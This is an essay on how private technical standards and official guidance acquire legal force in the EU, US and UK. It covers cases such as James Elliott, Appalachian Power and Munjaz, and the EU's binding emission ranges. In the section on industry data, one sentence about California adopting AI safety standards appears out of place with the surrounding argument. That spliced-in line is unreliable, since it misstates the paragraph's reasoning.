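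The treaty rules on free movement of goods are mainly addressed to governments, but the Court applied them to the DVGW, which was not part of one. As the European Law Blog explained in *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012), German law treated fittings certified by the DVGW as compliant, and the DVGW was in practice the only body that could certify them. A manufacturer could commission an individual expert report instead, but that was expensive and cumbersome, and nearly all German customers bought certified fittings. The Court judged the DVGW's standard by its effect on the market, although no law made certification compulsory.

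In the same year, the EU adopted a regulation on how the Commission and the standards bodies work together. In *The New Approach to the New Approach*, Schepel (2013) argued that the two developments amounted to a radical overhaul of the 1985 system, and that the judges and legislators probably hadn't planned one.

*James Elliott* went further. A construction company had laid 225 millimetres of crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The finished building's floors and ceilings cracked so badly that nobody could use it, and repairs cost €1.5 million. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell when air and water reach it. The company sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. The Irish High Court found that the stone failed the Irish version of the CEN standard, particularly on sulphur, and that the supplier had broken the contract.

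The Supreme Court set aside the High Court's finding that the stone was not fit for its purpose but upheld the finding that it was not of merchantable quality, as The Irish Times reported in *'Pyrite heave' case referred to European Court of Justice*. The Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice what legal status the standard had.

The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", so EU judges can interpret it, even though a private body writes it. Its reasons were that the standard's content determines which products get the presumption, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting. But the presumption exists only to let products circulate freely, so an Irish court deciding a contract dispute did not have to presume that stone meeting the standard was good enough for the buyer. The court also did not have to use the standard's test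 method and could rely on tests of stone dug out of the building.

Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees the decision as opening the way for courts to become more involved in technical standardisation. A harmonised standard is now law for the purpose of placing a product on the market, but a manufacturer that follows it may still lose a lawsuit brought by a dissatisfied customer.

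### Cigarettes and unpublished rules

An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods in certain ISO standards. This is incorporation by reference, the fourth step on the scale, so other test methods do not count. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the ISO method understates what smokers inhale. Filters have tiny holes that let in air, and a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them, whereas a smoking machine leaves them open.

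In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the method, in a judgment summarised in *Filter cigarettes* (2022). It held that the method bound cigarette manufacturers, who could obtain the text, but not the public generally, because the EU had never published the standards in the Official Journal. A Rotterdam court then decided that the standards could not be enforced against the foundation and that the method was inconsistent with the directive. On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked what difference it made that the foundation had seen the standards.

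In April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that people must have free access to a standard that EU law makes compulsory in this way, and that the EU must bear the cost, according to the Court's summary, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation had read the standards, so it could not insist on another method. TabakNee complained in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that the ruling lets manufacturers keep using the ISO method. Free access is a fair condition for binding people to a standard, but it does not correct a flawed measurement method.

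### Who pays for free standards

In March 2024, between the two cigarette judgments, the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to provide copies of four harmonised standards, three about toys and one about testing for the release of nickel. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had requested them. The Commission had refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, but the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Court reasoned that harmonised standards should be free of charge because they form part of EU law.

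Standards bodies have a serious objection to this, because the national bodies that make up CEN sell copies of the standards to help pay for writing them. Lawyers for the two groups said the ruling would require "a full reset" of the system and stop national bodies from selling harmonised standards, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). CEN and CENELEC (2024) replied that the judgment had left their copyright intact. They welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, an adviser who had proposed excluding copyright. In their view, a person who may read a standard still has no right to copy or republish it.

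ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, also object on the basis of their independence. They write standards for the whole world, without needing a request from the Commission, and many European standards reproduce theirs. When the Commission decided in September 2024 to release some of their standards, they sued. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue, among other things, that the Commission failed to consult them and never examined whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones. The distinction between harmonised and international standards has some force, because in *James Elliott* the Court had relied on the Commission's close control of the drafting.

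The EU chooses whether to write a private standard into its law. When it does, people affected by the law need to read the standard, so the April 2026 ruling sensibly puts the cost on the EU instead of ISO. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed that judgment too, noting that the Court had again taken no position on whether copyright exists in the standards. But public money may weaken the independence that these bodies want to protect, since a body that depends on the Commission for income will find it harder to refuse its requests.

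### Faster standards

The Commission's own complaint is that harmonised standards are delayed. The European Commission (2025) proposed extending "common specifications", which are technical requirements it adopts itself, to product laws that had no alternative to harmonised standards. Following these specifications gives a product the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC have long argued that common specifications should be a last resort, because otherwise the Commission could bypass the standards bodies whenever it disliked their pace or the standards they produced.

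On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. It wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow wider use of specifications from outside the European system, and let other standards organisations contribute. Firms could also use interim results to support a claim of conformity. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

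Smaller firms are less comfortable with it. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, supported the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small companies. The concern is reasonable, because committee members decide much of what a legal duty requires in practice, and a large manufacturer can spare an engineer for four years of meetings more easily than a small one can.

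### American deference and the toy standard

Voluntary standards work differently in American law, where they can prevent the regulator from making a rule. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1981, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own if compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. An industry that fears regulation therefore has good reason to write a decent standard and follow it.

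The standard remains voluntary, but it can acquire some legal force. If the safety commission has formally relied on it instead of issuing a rule, a company that learns its product does not meet the standard must report this to the commission.

Toys followed this voluntary model under ASTM F963, a standard published by ASTM International, a private standards body. In 2007, manufacturers recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint or small, powerful magnets. In the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, Congress made most of F963 a mandatory federal safety standard, starting 180 days after enactment, with hardly any change to its wording.

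Congress also required ASTM to notify the safety commission when it revises the standard. The revision becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the commission finds within the first 90 that it does not improve safety, so a private committee's text becomes law if the regulator does nothing. The 2023 edition of F963 became mandatory in April 2024. In Europe, a new edition of a harmonised standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission publishes a reference to it.

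Public.Resource.Org had also fought over access to such texts in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2023 that it could post standards incorporated into law. The court reasoned that posting them non-commercially was fair use, an exception to copyright. The result resembles the European one, except that the American court did not require the government to pay.

In Europe, a toymaker with an unusual design can depart from the harmonised standard and pay an independent body to examine the toy. In the United States, a toy that fails an applicable requirement of F963 is illegal to sell, even if the maker can prove that its design is safer.

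## When courts limit what regulators can do with guidance, from 1989

Congress voted to make the American toy standard compulsory, but regulators issue most official guidance without a vote. A regulator publishes an explanation of how it reads a law or plans to use its powers, and can change the text a month later. Critics object that this lets officials make law without following the procedure for doing so.

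Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to American regulators, described how agencies make law through guidance in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Congress passes a broad statute, the agency adds regulations that are nearly as broad, and the agency then issues hundreds of pages of guidance explaining what a few words in the regulations require. "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation," Randolph wrote.

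Regulators usually reply that guidance binds nobody and so needs no special procedure. This argument holds only if people can ignore the guidance in practice.

### European recommendations and guidelines

Salvatore Grimaldi wanted Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund to recognise a disease of the hand that was not on the country's official list. In the 1960s the European Commission had recommended that member states compensate workers with unlisted diseases who could prove that work was the cause. The European treaties give recommendations "no binding force", and in *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989) the Court of Justice held that Grimaldi could not claim a right under them. The Court also held that national judges must consider recommendations, especially when they help interpret national measures that implement them or when they supplement binding European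 law.

A recommendation can influence a judge, but the treaty doesn't let anyone ask the Court to annul it, even if they think it is unlawful. Belgium challenged that limit in *Belgium v Commission* (2018). The Commission had recommended principles for online gambling, covering matters such as advertising and the protection of minors. Belgium called the text a hidden directive, meaning binding law presented as a recommendation, and pointed out that under *Grimaldi* Belgian courts would have to consider it.

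The Court refused to hear the challenge. It reasoned that the treaty gives the EU's institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade", and that the Court could annul a recommendation only if it was not genuinely a recommendation. The Court judges this by the text's wording, content, purpose and context. The gambling text was mostly in optional terms, and it expressly left states free to regulate gambling. Belgium argued that the Dutch and German versions sounded more like orders, but the Court held that no single language version could settle the matter.

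Belgium lost the case, but the judgment was still of some use to its side. According to Public Gaming's *Court of Justice judgment in Case C-16/16 P Belgium vs European Commission* (2018), the head of the European Lotteries Association welcomed the judgment because it left no doubt that states could keep their stricter policies. When a court declines to review a text because it isn't binding, the text becomes easier to ignore.

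Banks have less freedom to do that. An EU regulation requires them and their national supervisors to "make every effort to comply" with guidelines from the European Banking Authority, and a supervisor that does not comply must give its reasons. In 2016 the Authority issued guidelines on how banks should design, test and monitor products for consumers. The French supervisor announced that it would comply and that the guidelines applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked France's highest administrative court to annul this announcement, arguing that the Authority had exceeded its powers.

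The French court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice, which decided it in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The Court again ruled out a direct action for annulment, but held that it could examine the guidelines' validity when a national court asked it to. It found them valid. A commentary, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, calls the reasoning "rather ambiguous", because an act without binding effects would normally escape review. The result is still sensible, since banks had to make every effort to follow the guidelines and somebody should be able to check that they were lawful.

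The indirect route succeeded in another 2021 case, in which the Court held that a recommendation from the same banking authority was invalid. But this route requires a national dispute and a judge willing to refer the question. Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the French federation later challenged banking guidelines again, and that the French court did not refer the case.

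### A hospital that departed from the code

British courts have been more specific about what a public body must do before it departs from guidance. The Mental Health Act 1983 requires the health minister to issue a code of practice for hospitals. The 1999 code advised that a doctor should review every four hours whether a patient still needed to be in seclusion, which means confined alone in a room to protect others. Ashworth, a high-security hospital, wrote its own policy, which required only three medical reviews a week from the eighth day of seclusion, compared with 42 under the code.

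A patient whom Ashworth had once secluded for 18 days challenged the policy. In *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the policy by three votes to two. Lord Bingham held that the code was guidance, not instruction, but that a hospital should depart from it only for "cogent reasons", which a court should examine closely when the subject is as sensitive as seclusion. The code deserved this weight partly because the minister had to consult the bodies concerned and either House of Parliament could have demanded changes. British law can therefore give more weight to guidance that has been through more procedure, which partly answers the complaint that guidance lacks it.

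Four doctors and two nursing directors gave evidence for Ashworth. The hospital argued that the code was written for mental hospitals in general, without considering Ashworth's unusually dangerous patients or those who needed seclusion for more than a few days. In its experience, the condition of such patients changed slowly. Other experts strongly disagreed, but Lord Bingham thought that judges should not settle a professional dispute when the hospital had good reasons for its choice.

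The Court of Appeal had been stricter. It would have let a hospital depart from the code for an individual patient or a well-defined group, but not as a general policy. Lord Steyn, dissenting, agreed. He described the code as soft law that partly filled a gap in an outdated statute, and observed that Ashworth's policy probably gave patients less protection. His concern was serious, because these patients could not choose another hospital. But the Court of Appeal's rule would have made the code close to compulsory, although Parliament had left the final decision to hospitals. Lord Bingham's test is a clear example of the second step on the scale of hardness, where departure needs reasons.

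### American guidance that reads like an order

In the United States, courts more often ask whether the agency should have made a regulation instead. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and consider them. This procedure, called notice and comment, can take years. Randolph mentioned a car safety rule that had gone through sixty rounds of it. The Act exempts from notice and comment interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, and policy statements, in which it says how it intends to use its discretion.

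*Appalachian Power* concerned the limits of this exemption. Large sources of air pollution need permits from their states, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block a permit by objecting to it. A 1992 regulation required states to add "periodic monitoring" to a permit if the underlying emission limit didn't include any. In 1998 EPA officials released a 19-page guidance document directing states to check whether existing monitoring was good enough, and to require more if it wasn't. The power companies said that changing from yearly to monthly smokestack tests would be expensive, because a single test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

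The EPA argued that the document bound nobody, and pointed to a disclaimer in the last paragraph. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, noting that the agency had attached the same language to all its guidance since 1991. Randolph wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a Russian tsar's decree. The court held that guidance is binding in practice if, for example, an agency bases enforcement on it or leads states to believe that permits will be invalid unless they follow it. It set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its regulation without the required notice and comment. In 2011 the court rejected EPA guidance on ozone for the same reason, according to Justia's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2011).

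Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), found that judges mainly look for mandatory words such as "shall", and that lawyers at several agencies have learned to keep those words out of guidance. He found only one appeals court decision that clearly rejected guidance solely because officials applied it rigidly.

The results are hard to predict. The D.C. Circuit (2019) called this area of law "byzantine", and the D.C. Circuit (2020) called the question of whether an agency's action is final enough to review "seemingly labyrinthine". Both cases concerned EPA documents that could ease the burden on polluters, and in both the court decided it could not review them.

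### Later Supreme Court rulings

In 2006 the Department of Labor advised that typical mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay. In 2010 it reversed itself without notice and comment. D.C. Circuit precedent required notice and comment before an agency could significantly change an interpretation it had settled on. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Court reasoned that because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for an agency's first interpretation, it does not require them when the agency changes that interpretation.

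*Perez* makes guidance less reliable for the companies that follow it. The Supreme Court noted some protections, including a safe harbour in the overtime law for employers who rely in good faith on the department's written interpretation, but many other laws have nothing similar.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling changed less for guidance than for regulations, because courts had generally denied *Chevron* deference to informal guidance since about 2000. Courts still give guidance the weaker deference described in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the agency's view is.

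The ruling also allows Congress to let an agency decide what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". When Congress does so, judges should respect that choice and check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. But if Congress tells companies to act reasonably and gives the agency no power to define the word, judges may find the agency's guide persuasive but don't have to follow it.

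Before the ruling, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* predicted that agencies would rely more on guidance if *Chevron* fell. That is plausible, because regulations still take as long to make and courts now defer to them less.

### Why firms follow guidance anyway

Court cases reveal little about firms that comply with guidance without challenging it. To learn about these firms, Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. About 26 per cent worked in federal agencies, 48 per cent in industry, and 19 per cent in non-profits and unions. The interviewees covered eight areas of regulation, and nearly half were experts on either the EPA or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

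Many firms follow guidance because they need the agency's approval before they can do business. A former senior FDA official summed up the rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants", then "do it and don't argue". Delay can put as much pressure on a firm as refusal. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, so a long series of questions from the agency may let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill is freer to argue, because it can keep operating under its old air permit if it applies on time to renew it.

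Other firms want the regulator's trust. Bank examiners return regularly, and no bank complies with every rule all the time, so banks want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones. One interviewee thought a bank would give up a business line worth $10 million or $20 million rather than antagonise its regulator over guidance, but might fight to keep one worth $100 million.

The compliance officers and regulatory specialists who handle guidance inside a company are often not lawyers, and many care more about what the agency wants than about whether a document is legally binding.

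Finally, firms consider the risk of an enforcement case. Parrillo lists four factors, which can be combined into a rough formula for the expected cost of ignoring guidance:

*p* × (*C* + *q* × *S*),

where *p* is the probability that the agency notices and brings a case, *C* is the cost of the case whoever wins, *q* is the probability that the firm loses, and *S* is the cost of the penalty. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *C* is $2 million, *q* is 10 per cent and *S* is $5 million. The expected cost is $500,000. Even if the firm were certain to win, it would still be $400,000, so a firm that could follow the guidance for $300,000 would do so.

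Firms follow guidance less closely where these pressures are weak. Interviewees cited workplace safety, where inspectors reach the average employer about once in seventy years. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance closely until their product is registered, but an EPA official said that after registration they can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

An agency could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but officials have reason to refuse because competitors complain, other firms ask for the same treatment, and each request takes staff time. Parrillo therefore disagrees with Robert Anthony's influential 1992 article, which argued that agencies often intended to coerce firms through guidance. Parrillo attributes most of the pressure to how Congress designed the regulatory programmes, and argues that it would exist whatever officials intended.

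Interviews are a good way to discover such reasons, but they cannot measure how common each one is. Parrillo found interviewees by referral, starting with contacts of the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that supported the study. This method favours people who know a lot about guidance over, say, a small factory owner who has never heard of it.

Interviews also record what people believe about regulators, which may be wrong. Several interviewees thought companies exaggerated the risk of retaliation by the FDA, although the fear alone could make a company comply. Parrillo cites a statistical study on whether good relations with regulators help, which covered air and water permits in six states in the 1990s. Companies with better compliance records got their permits faster, though such companies may also write better applications.

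### Advice without a hearing

Without guidance, many firms would have to guess what regulators expect. One former FDA official thought drug companies should be grateful to learn, before spending $100 million on a study, that the agency will reject its design. Agencies can also correct guidance quickly, and small firms can read it without hiring a lawyer. If courts required notice and comment for every influential document, agencies would probably publish less, and more firms would first learn an agency's views in an enforcement case. Companies accused of weak data security already complain that they had no fair notice of what the regulator expected.

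The critics are right that nobody elected the people who write guidance, that those affected may get no hearing, and that a careful disclaimer can make a document hard to challenge. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *How agencies make law without making law* recommends that Congress strike down guidance that works like a regulation. The foundation also supported a Nebraska bill to stop state agencies from treating advisory documents as enforceable law, but the bill did not advance.

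The objection is strongest where a firm needs approval before it can act. A drug company, for example, gains little from being told it may ignore the FDA's advice. The objection is much weaker where a firm can go ahead and defend itself later at a tolerable cost. A single procedure for all guidance would treat both situations the same way.

Parrillo prefers that agencies grant exceptions, publish the reason for each one, and offer the same exception to others in the same position. This approach would be fairer than rigid guidance or private favours, but it takes money and staff. It also does little for the people a regulation protects. If guidance relaxes a pollution requirement, the factory will follow it, and the neighbours are unlikely to attend every permit proceeding to ask for something stricter. Parrillo suggests that agencies usually ask for the views of these people and the groups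 that represent them when they first issue the guidance.

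## How European pollution guidance became binding limits, 1996 to 2026

In *Appalachian Power*, American power companies complained that guidance on pollution permits worked like a regulation. Europe had nearly the opposite problem, because local authorities could easily depart from its detailed, expert guidance on permits, and many did. In 2010 the EU's legislature made the most important numbers in that guidance binding.

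### A duty to use the best available techniques

*Council Directive 96/61/EC* (1996) required large industrial sites to have a permit covering air, water and land together. The sites ranged from refineries and steelworks to farms with places for more than 2,000 fattening pigs. A single permit mattered because separate rules can encourage firms to shift pollution between air, water and land. A power station might wash the sulphur out of its smoke and release the dirty water into a river.

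Permit limits had to be based on the "best available techniques", and the directive defined each word. Techniques included a plant's equipment and the way a firm designed, ran and eventually closed the plant. The best were those that most effectively protected the environment as a whole. A technique was available if the industry could use it on a practical scale and at a viable cost, even if nobody in the country did so. This resembles Hand's reasoning about the tugboats. If cement works in Germany ran a better filter at a reasonable cost, a cement works elsewhere could not defend its old one by saying that all its domestic competitors had the same.

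The definition still left most decisions to local officials. They had to consider the plant's design, its location and the local environment, and they could not order the firm to buy a particular machine. An official who handles one glassworks permit every ten years is unlikely to know what the cleanest glassworks in Europe emits. The directive therefore required the European Commission to organise an exchange of information between governments and industry and to publish the results every three years.

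### The Seville process

The Commission gave this job to a bureau at its research centre in Seville. For each industry, the bureau brings together government officials, company experts and environmental groups. They write a reference document, often several hundred pages long, that describes the techniques in use, their emissions, and the techniques that count as best.

At first these documents had little legal weight. An annex to the 1996 directive listed twelve things to consider when deciding which techniques were best, including the age of the plant and the risk of accidents. The Commission's published information came last on the list. Authorities had to consider it, but the directive did not require them to justify a weaker limit. That puts the documents between the first and second steps on the scale of hardness.

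The timetable was loose as well. Existing plants had until October 2007 to meet the main requirements. After that, authorities had to review permits "periodically", with no fixed interval, and whenever better techniques could greatly cut emissions without excessive cost.

### Uneven permits

The Commission reviewed the system in 2007 and concluded that many permits departed from the reference documents with little or no justification. Similar plants could face quite different limits depending on the country.

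National authorities had a reason to be lenient, because much of the harm from pollution can fall on other countries while the jobs usually stay at home. Suppose a filter would cost a power station €10 million a year and prevent €16 million of harm, €10 million of it to people downwind in other countries. The filter is worth its cost to Europe as a whole, but not to an authority that counts only the €6 million of harm at home. In terms of Hand's formula, that authority has left most of the loss out of *L*. If it also worries that the power station's foreign competitors have more lenient permits, it has even less reason to be strict.

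An authority that could cite local conditions without having to prove much about them could justify almost any permit limit. Letting permits vary was still defensible, because the same smoke does more harm in a narrow valley than on a windy coast, and an old boiler may have no room beside it for new equipment.

### What the 2010 directive changed

In 2010, the EU replaced the old system with the Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU*). The reference documents remain sources of information, but the Commission now adopts their main findings, known as conclusions, as a legally binding decision.

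The EU's General Court described the procedure's two stages in *Poland v Commission* (2021). In the first, a technical working group drafts the reference document, and a forum that includes governments, industry and environmental groups gives its opinion on the final draft. In the second, the Commission puts the conclusions to a committee of member-state representatives and adopts them if a qualified majority votes in favour.

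Many conclusions give the range of emission levels that plants achieve when they use the best available techniques. The authority must set permit limits that keep a plant's emissions at or below the top of that range in normal operation. Within four years after the conclusions on a plant's main activity are published, the authority must update the permit and make sure the plant complies.

A firm can choose any technique, including one that nobody in Seville considered, as long as the authority checks it against the directive's criteria and emissions stay within the range. So the inventor of a better filter is in a stronger position than the American toymaker whose safer design fails the compulsory toy standard. An authority can also set a stricter limit than the conclusions require.

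For emissions, the ranges are close to the fourth step on the scale. A plant that exceeds them cannot defend itself by showing that it protects the environment in some other way. It can ask for an exception only if meeting the range would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth because of the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. Being short of money is not enough. The authority must publish its reasons and reconsider the exception each time it reviews the permit.

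### A coal plant's nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The Commission's 2017 conclusions on large combustion plants set a range for these gases of 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of waste gas, averaged over a year, for existing power stations that burn powdered coal and have a heat input of at least 300 megawatts. The 2010 directive also contains an older fallback rule, a fixed maximum for each kind of combustion plant. For the same power stations the maximum is 200 milligrams per cubic metre, measured mainly as a monthly average.

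Suppose the power station releases 10 billion cubic metres of waste gas a year. If its emissions averaged exactly the permitted level, it would emit the following amounts.

| Limit | Milligrams per cubic metre | Tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback limit | 200 | 2,000 |
| Top of the range | 150 | 1,500 |
| Bottom of the range | 65 | 650 |

The conclusions therefore cut emissions by at least 500 tonnes a year compared with the fallback. The choice of limit within the range matters more, since the top and bottom differ by 850 tonnes.

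Suppose the power station emits 180 milligrams and asks for an exception. Cutting that to 150 would prevent 300 tonnes of emissions a year, but the equipment would cost €9 million a year because the site is cramped. If each tonne does €10,000 worth of harm, the benefit is €3 million, a third of the cost. The directive sets no multiple at which the cost becomes disproportionate, and neither did the British court in *Edwards*. The authority might let the power station stay at 180 milligrams, but it could not allow more than 200, because the fallback limit still applies.

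### Poland wins on the voting rules

Belgium had failed to get the EU's gambling recommendation annulled because it was not binding. Poland's challenge to the combustion conclusions did not face that obstacle, because the conclusions were binding. Poland argued that the levels for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride were disproportionate and based on incorrect and unrepresentative data. It also objected to an exception for engines on certain islands. The General Court decided only Poland's first argument, which concerned how the committee had voted.

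The EU was changing its voting rules at the time. Until 31 March 2017, a government could ask for a vote under the old rules, which gave each country a fixed number of votes. Poland asked on 30 March, but the Commission refused because the committee was due to vote on 28 April, after the deadline.

Under the new rules, the conclusions needed the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Twenty countries, with 65.14 per cent of the population, voted in favour, and eight voted against. The conclusions passed by a margin equivalent to roughly 700,000 people in a union of about 510 million. The General Court found that they would have fallen short under the old rules, which required at least 260 of 352 weighted votes.

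Neither the treaty's wording nor a comparison of its language versions settled whether the vote also had to take place by the deadline. The Court sided with Poland because a right to make a request until 31 March would mean little if a request made on 30 March came too late to have any effect. The Commission had warned that one country could keep the old rules in force indefinitely. The Court answered that the request had a deadline, and that the old rules would stop applying once the committee had voted on the text concerned. Breaking a voting rule is enough to annul a decision, even if the breach did not harm the country that complains.

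Poland's victory made little difference to power stations. The Court kept the conclusions in force for up to twelve months, over Poland's objection, to protect the environment and avoid confusion over permits. Operators still had to comply by 17 August 2021, as the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, noted in *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid*.

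The Commission appealed but could not wait for the result, so in November 2021 it adopted a replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021), with an identical technical annex. This time the conclusions won enough support under the old voting rules. Agence Europe (2022) reported in *Emissions from large combustion plants, Commission has adopted a new decision* that member states had backed them. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in July 2022, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2022).

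When guidance becomes binding, its opponents have a reason to check every step of its adoption. A procedural argument is often easier to win than a technical one, because judges can count votes more confidently than they can assess mercury measurements. Poland's complaint about the data was potentially more important, because it might have changed the limits, but the Court never ruled on it.

### Effects on pollution

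The Commission's 2020 evaluation of the directive was mostly favourable. It found that the directive had reduced emissions to air, though the effect on water was harder to establish, and that authorities had granted few exceptions. But the evaluation came before the combustion limits took effect in August 2021, and old coal plants had some of the strongest reasons to ask for exceptions.

One such request reached the Court of Justice. Bulgaria had allowed Maritsa East 2, a very large power station that burns lignite (a soft brown coal), to exceed the range for sulphur dioxide. Campaigners objected that the air nearby already broke EU limits for the same gas. In March 2023 the Court held that an authority must consider other sources of pollution in the area and must refuse an exception that could contribute to a breach of those air quality limits. The judgment therefore allows fewer exceptions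 than a comparison of the plant's costs and benefits alone would.

According to the European Environment Agency, sulphur dioxide and dust emissions from the EU's large combustion plants fell by more than 80 per cent between 2004 and 2020, and nitrogen oxides by more than half. The binding conclusions for these plants cannot explain much of that fall, because operators did not have to comply until 2021. Some operators may have invested early, but fixed limits in older laws were already forcing plants to install filters, and many countries were replacing coal with gas and wind power. The figures are better evidence that pollution law as a whole works than that the 2010 change worked.

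A stronger test would compare industries. The Commission published binding conclusions for glass and steel in 2012 and for cement in 2013, several years before those for power stations, so researchers could check whether emissions in each industry fell faster after its own conclusions took effect. They would still need to allow for changes in production and fuel prices.

The evidence is clearer on how authorities use the ranges. When the Commission prepared its next reform, it found that most permits set limits at the lenient end. In the coal example, a range of 65 to 150 milligrams would in practice be a limit of 150. The directive had stopped authorities from setting limits above the range but had given them little reason to set stricter ones within it.

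The ranges also leave a large gap, because permits generally may not limit carbon dioxide from plants covered by the EU's emissions trading system. Campaigners who wanted courts to order carbon dioxide cuts therefore had to rely on broader legal duties.

### Industry data and industry limits

Much of the Seville bureau's information comes from the companies whose emissions it will help to limit. Greenpeace complained in 2015 that more than half of the 352 members of the working group on large combustion plants worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups.

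Companies can influence a range without falsifying anything. Suppose ten well-run plants emit between 60 and 150 milligrams, and the working group takes the highest figure as the top of the range. If companies persuade the group to include an eleventh plant that emits 180, the top rises to 180, even though the other ten show that lower emissions are achievable. Choosing which plants count as well run may therefore matter as much as measuring their emissions accurately.

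The usual reply is that only the operators have the data. They measure their own chimneys, often continuously and over many years, and a public body would have to spend a great deal to collect the same information. Industry also does not have the final say. A 2012 Commission decision sets out how to collect the data and check their quality, environmental groups can contest the drafts, and national governments vote on the result. Poland complained that the data had produced limits that were too strict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry simply writes its own rules.

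This is a good defence of using company data, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Other participants can question the figures companies submit, but they may never learn about a cleaner plant that no company put forward. Governments also vote after the working group has done most of the technical work. More independent measurement would help, even at a small sample of plants. It would also help if California adopted a proposal for the state to set AI safety standards, because developers hold most of the relevant test results.

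### The 2024 revision

The EU tried to curb lenient permits with *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024). Authorities must now consider the whole range and set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The operator has to assess whether it can reach the strict end. For the coal plant, the starting point is therefore 65 milligrams, and the operator needs evidence to justify a higher limit. How strict permits become will depend largely on how critically authorities read that evidence, since the operator again supplies it.

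The revision also requires the maximum fine for the most serious breaches by companies to be at least 3 per cent of their annual turnover in the EU. People whose health suffers because of illegal pollution gain a right to compensation (M.G., *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas de emisiones*, 2026). The Commission had proposed shifting part of the burden of proof to the polluter, but the final text left this out. A claimant may therefore find it fairly easy to show that a factory exceeded its permit but much harder to prove that the excess pollution caused a particular case of asthma.

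A directive generally needs national legislation to take full effect. The 27 member states had until 1 July 2026 to pass theirs, and none had told the Commission by then that it had finished. On 25 September the Commission opened legal proceedings against all of them and gave them two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The ranges adopted under the 2010 directive are still binding, but the duty to aim for the strict end of those ranges depends largely on the missing national laws.

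The Commission may have contributed to the delay. In December 2025, seven months before the deadline, it proposed to loosen parts of the revision. The European Parliament's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* summarises the changes. Operators would have until 2030 instead of 2027 to set up an environmental management system, a set of internal procedures for controlling pollution. They would no longer need to have it audited, list their hazardous chemicals in it or include a plan for cleaner production. The proposal also addresses a practical problem with some provisions of the revision, which would have required authorities to start revising every permit in July 2026, with no transition period.

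The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, said in *Environmental Omnibus* that the changes would give "industrial laggards a free pass". Its criticism is strongest on the audits, since a company's internal procedures are worth less if nobody outside the company checks them. ESG Post's *EU Council backs regulatory shake-up to slash environmental red tape* reported that national governments had agreed to support a simplification package. In mid-October 2026 they were still negotiating the details with the European Parliament. Governments were facing legal action for failing to adopt a set of rules while they negotiated changes to some of those rules.

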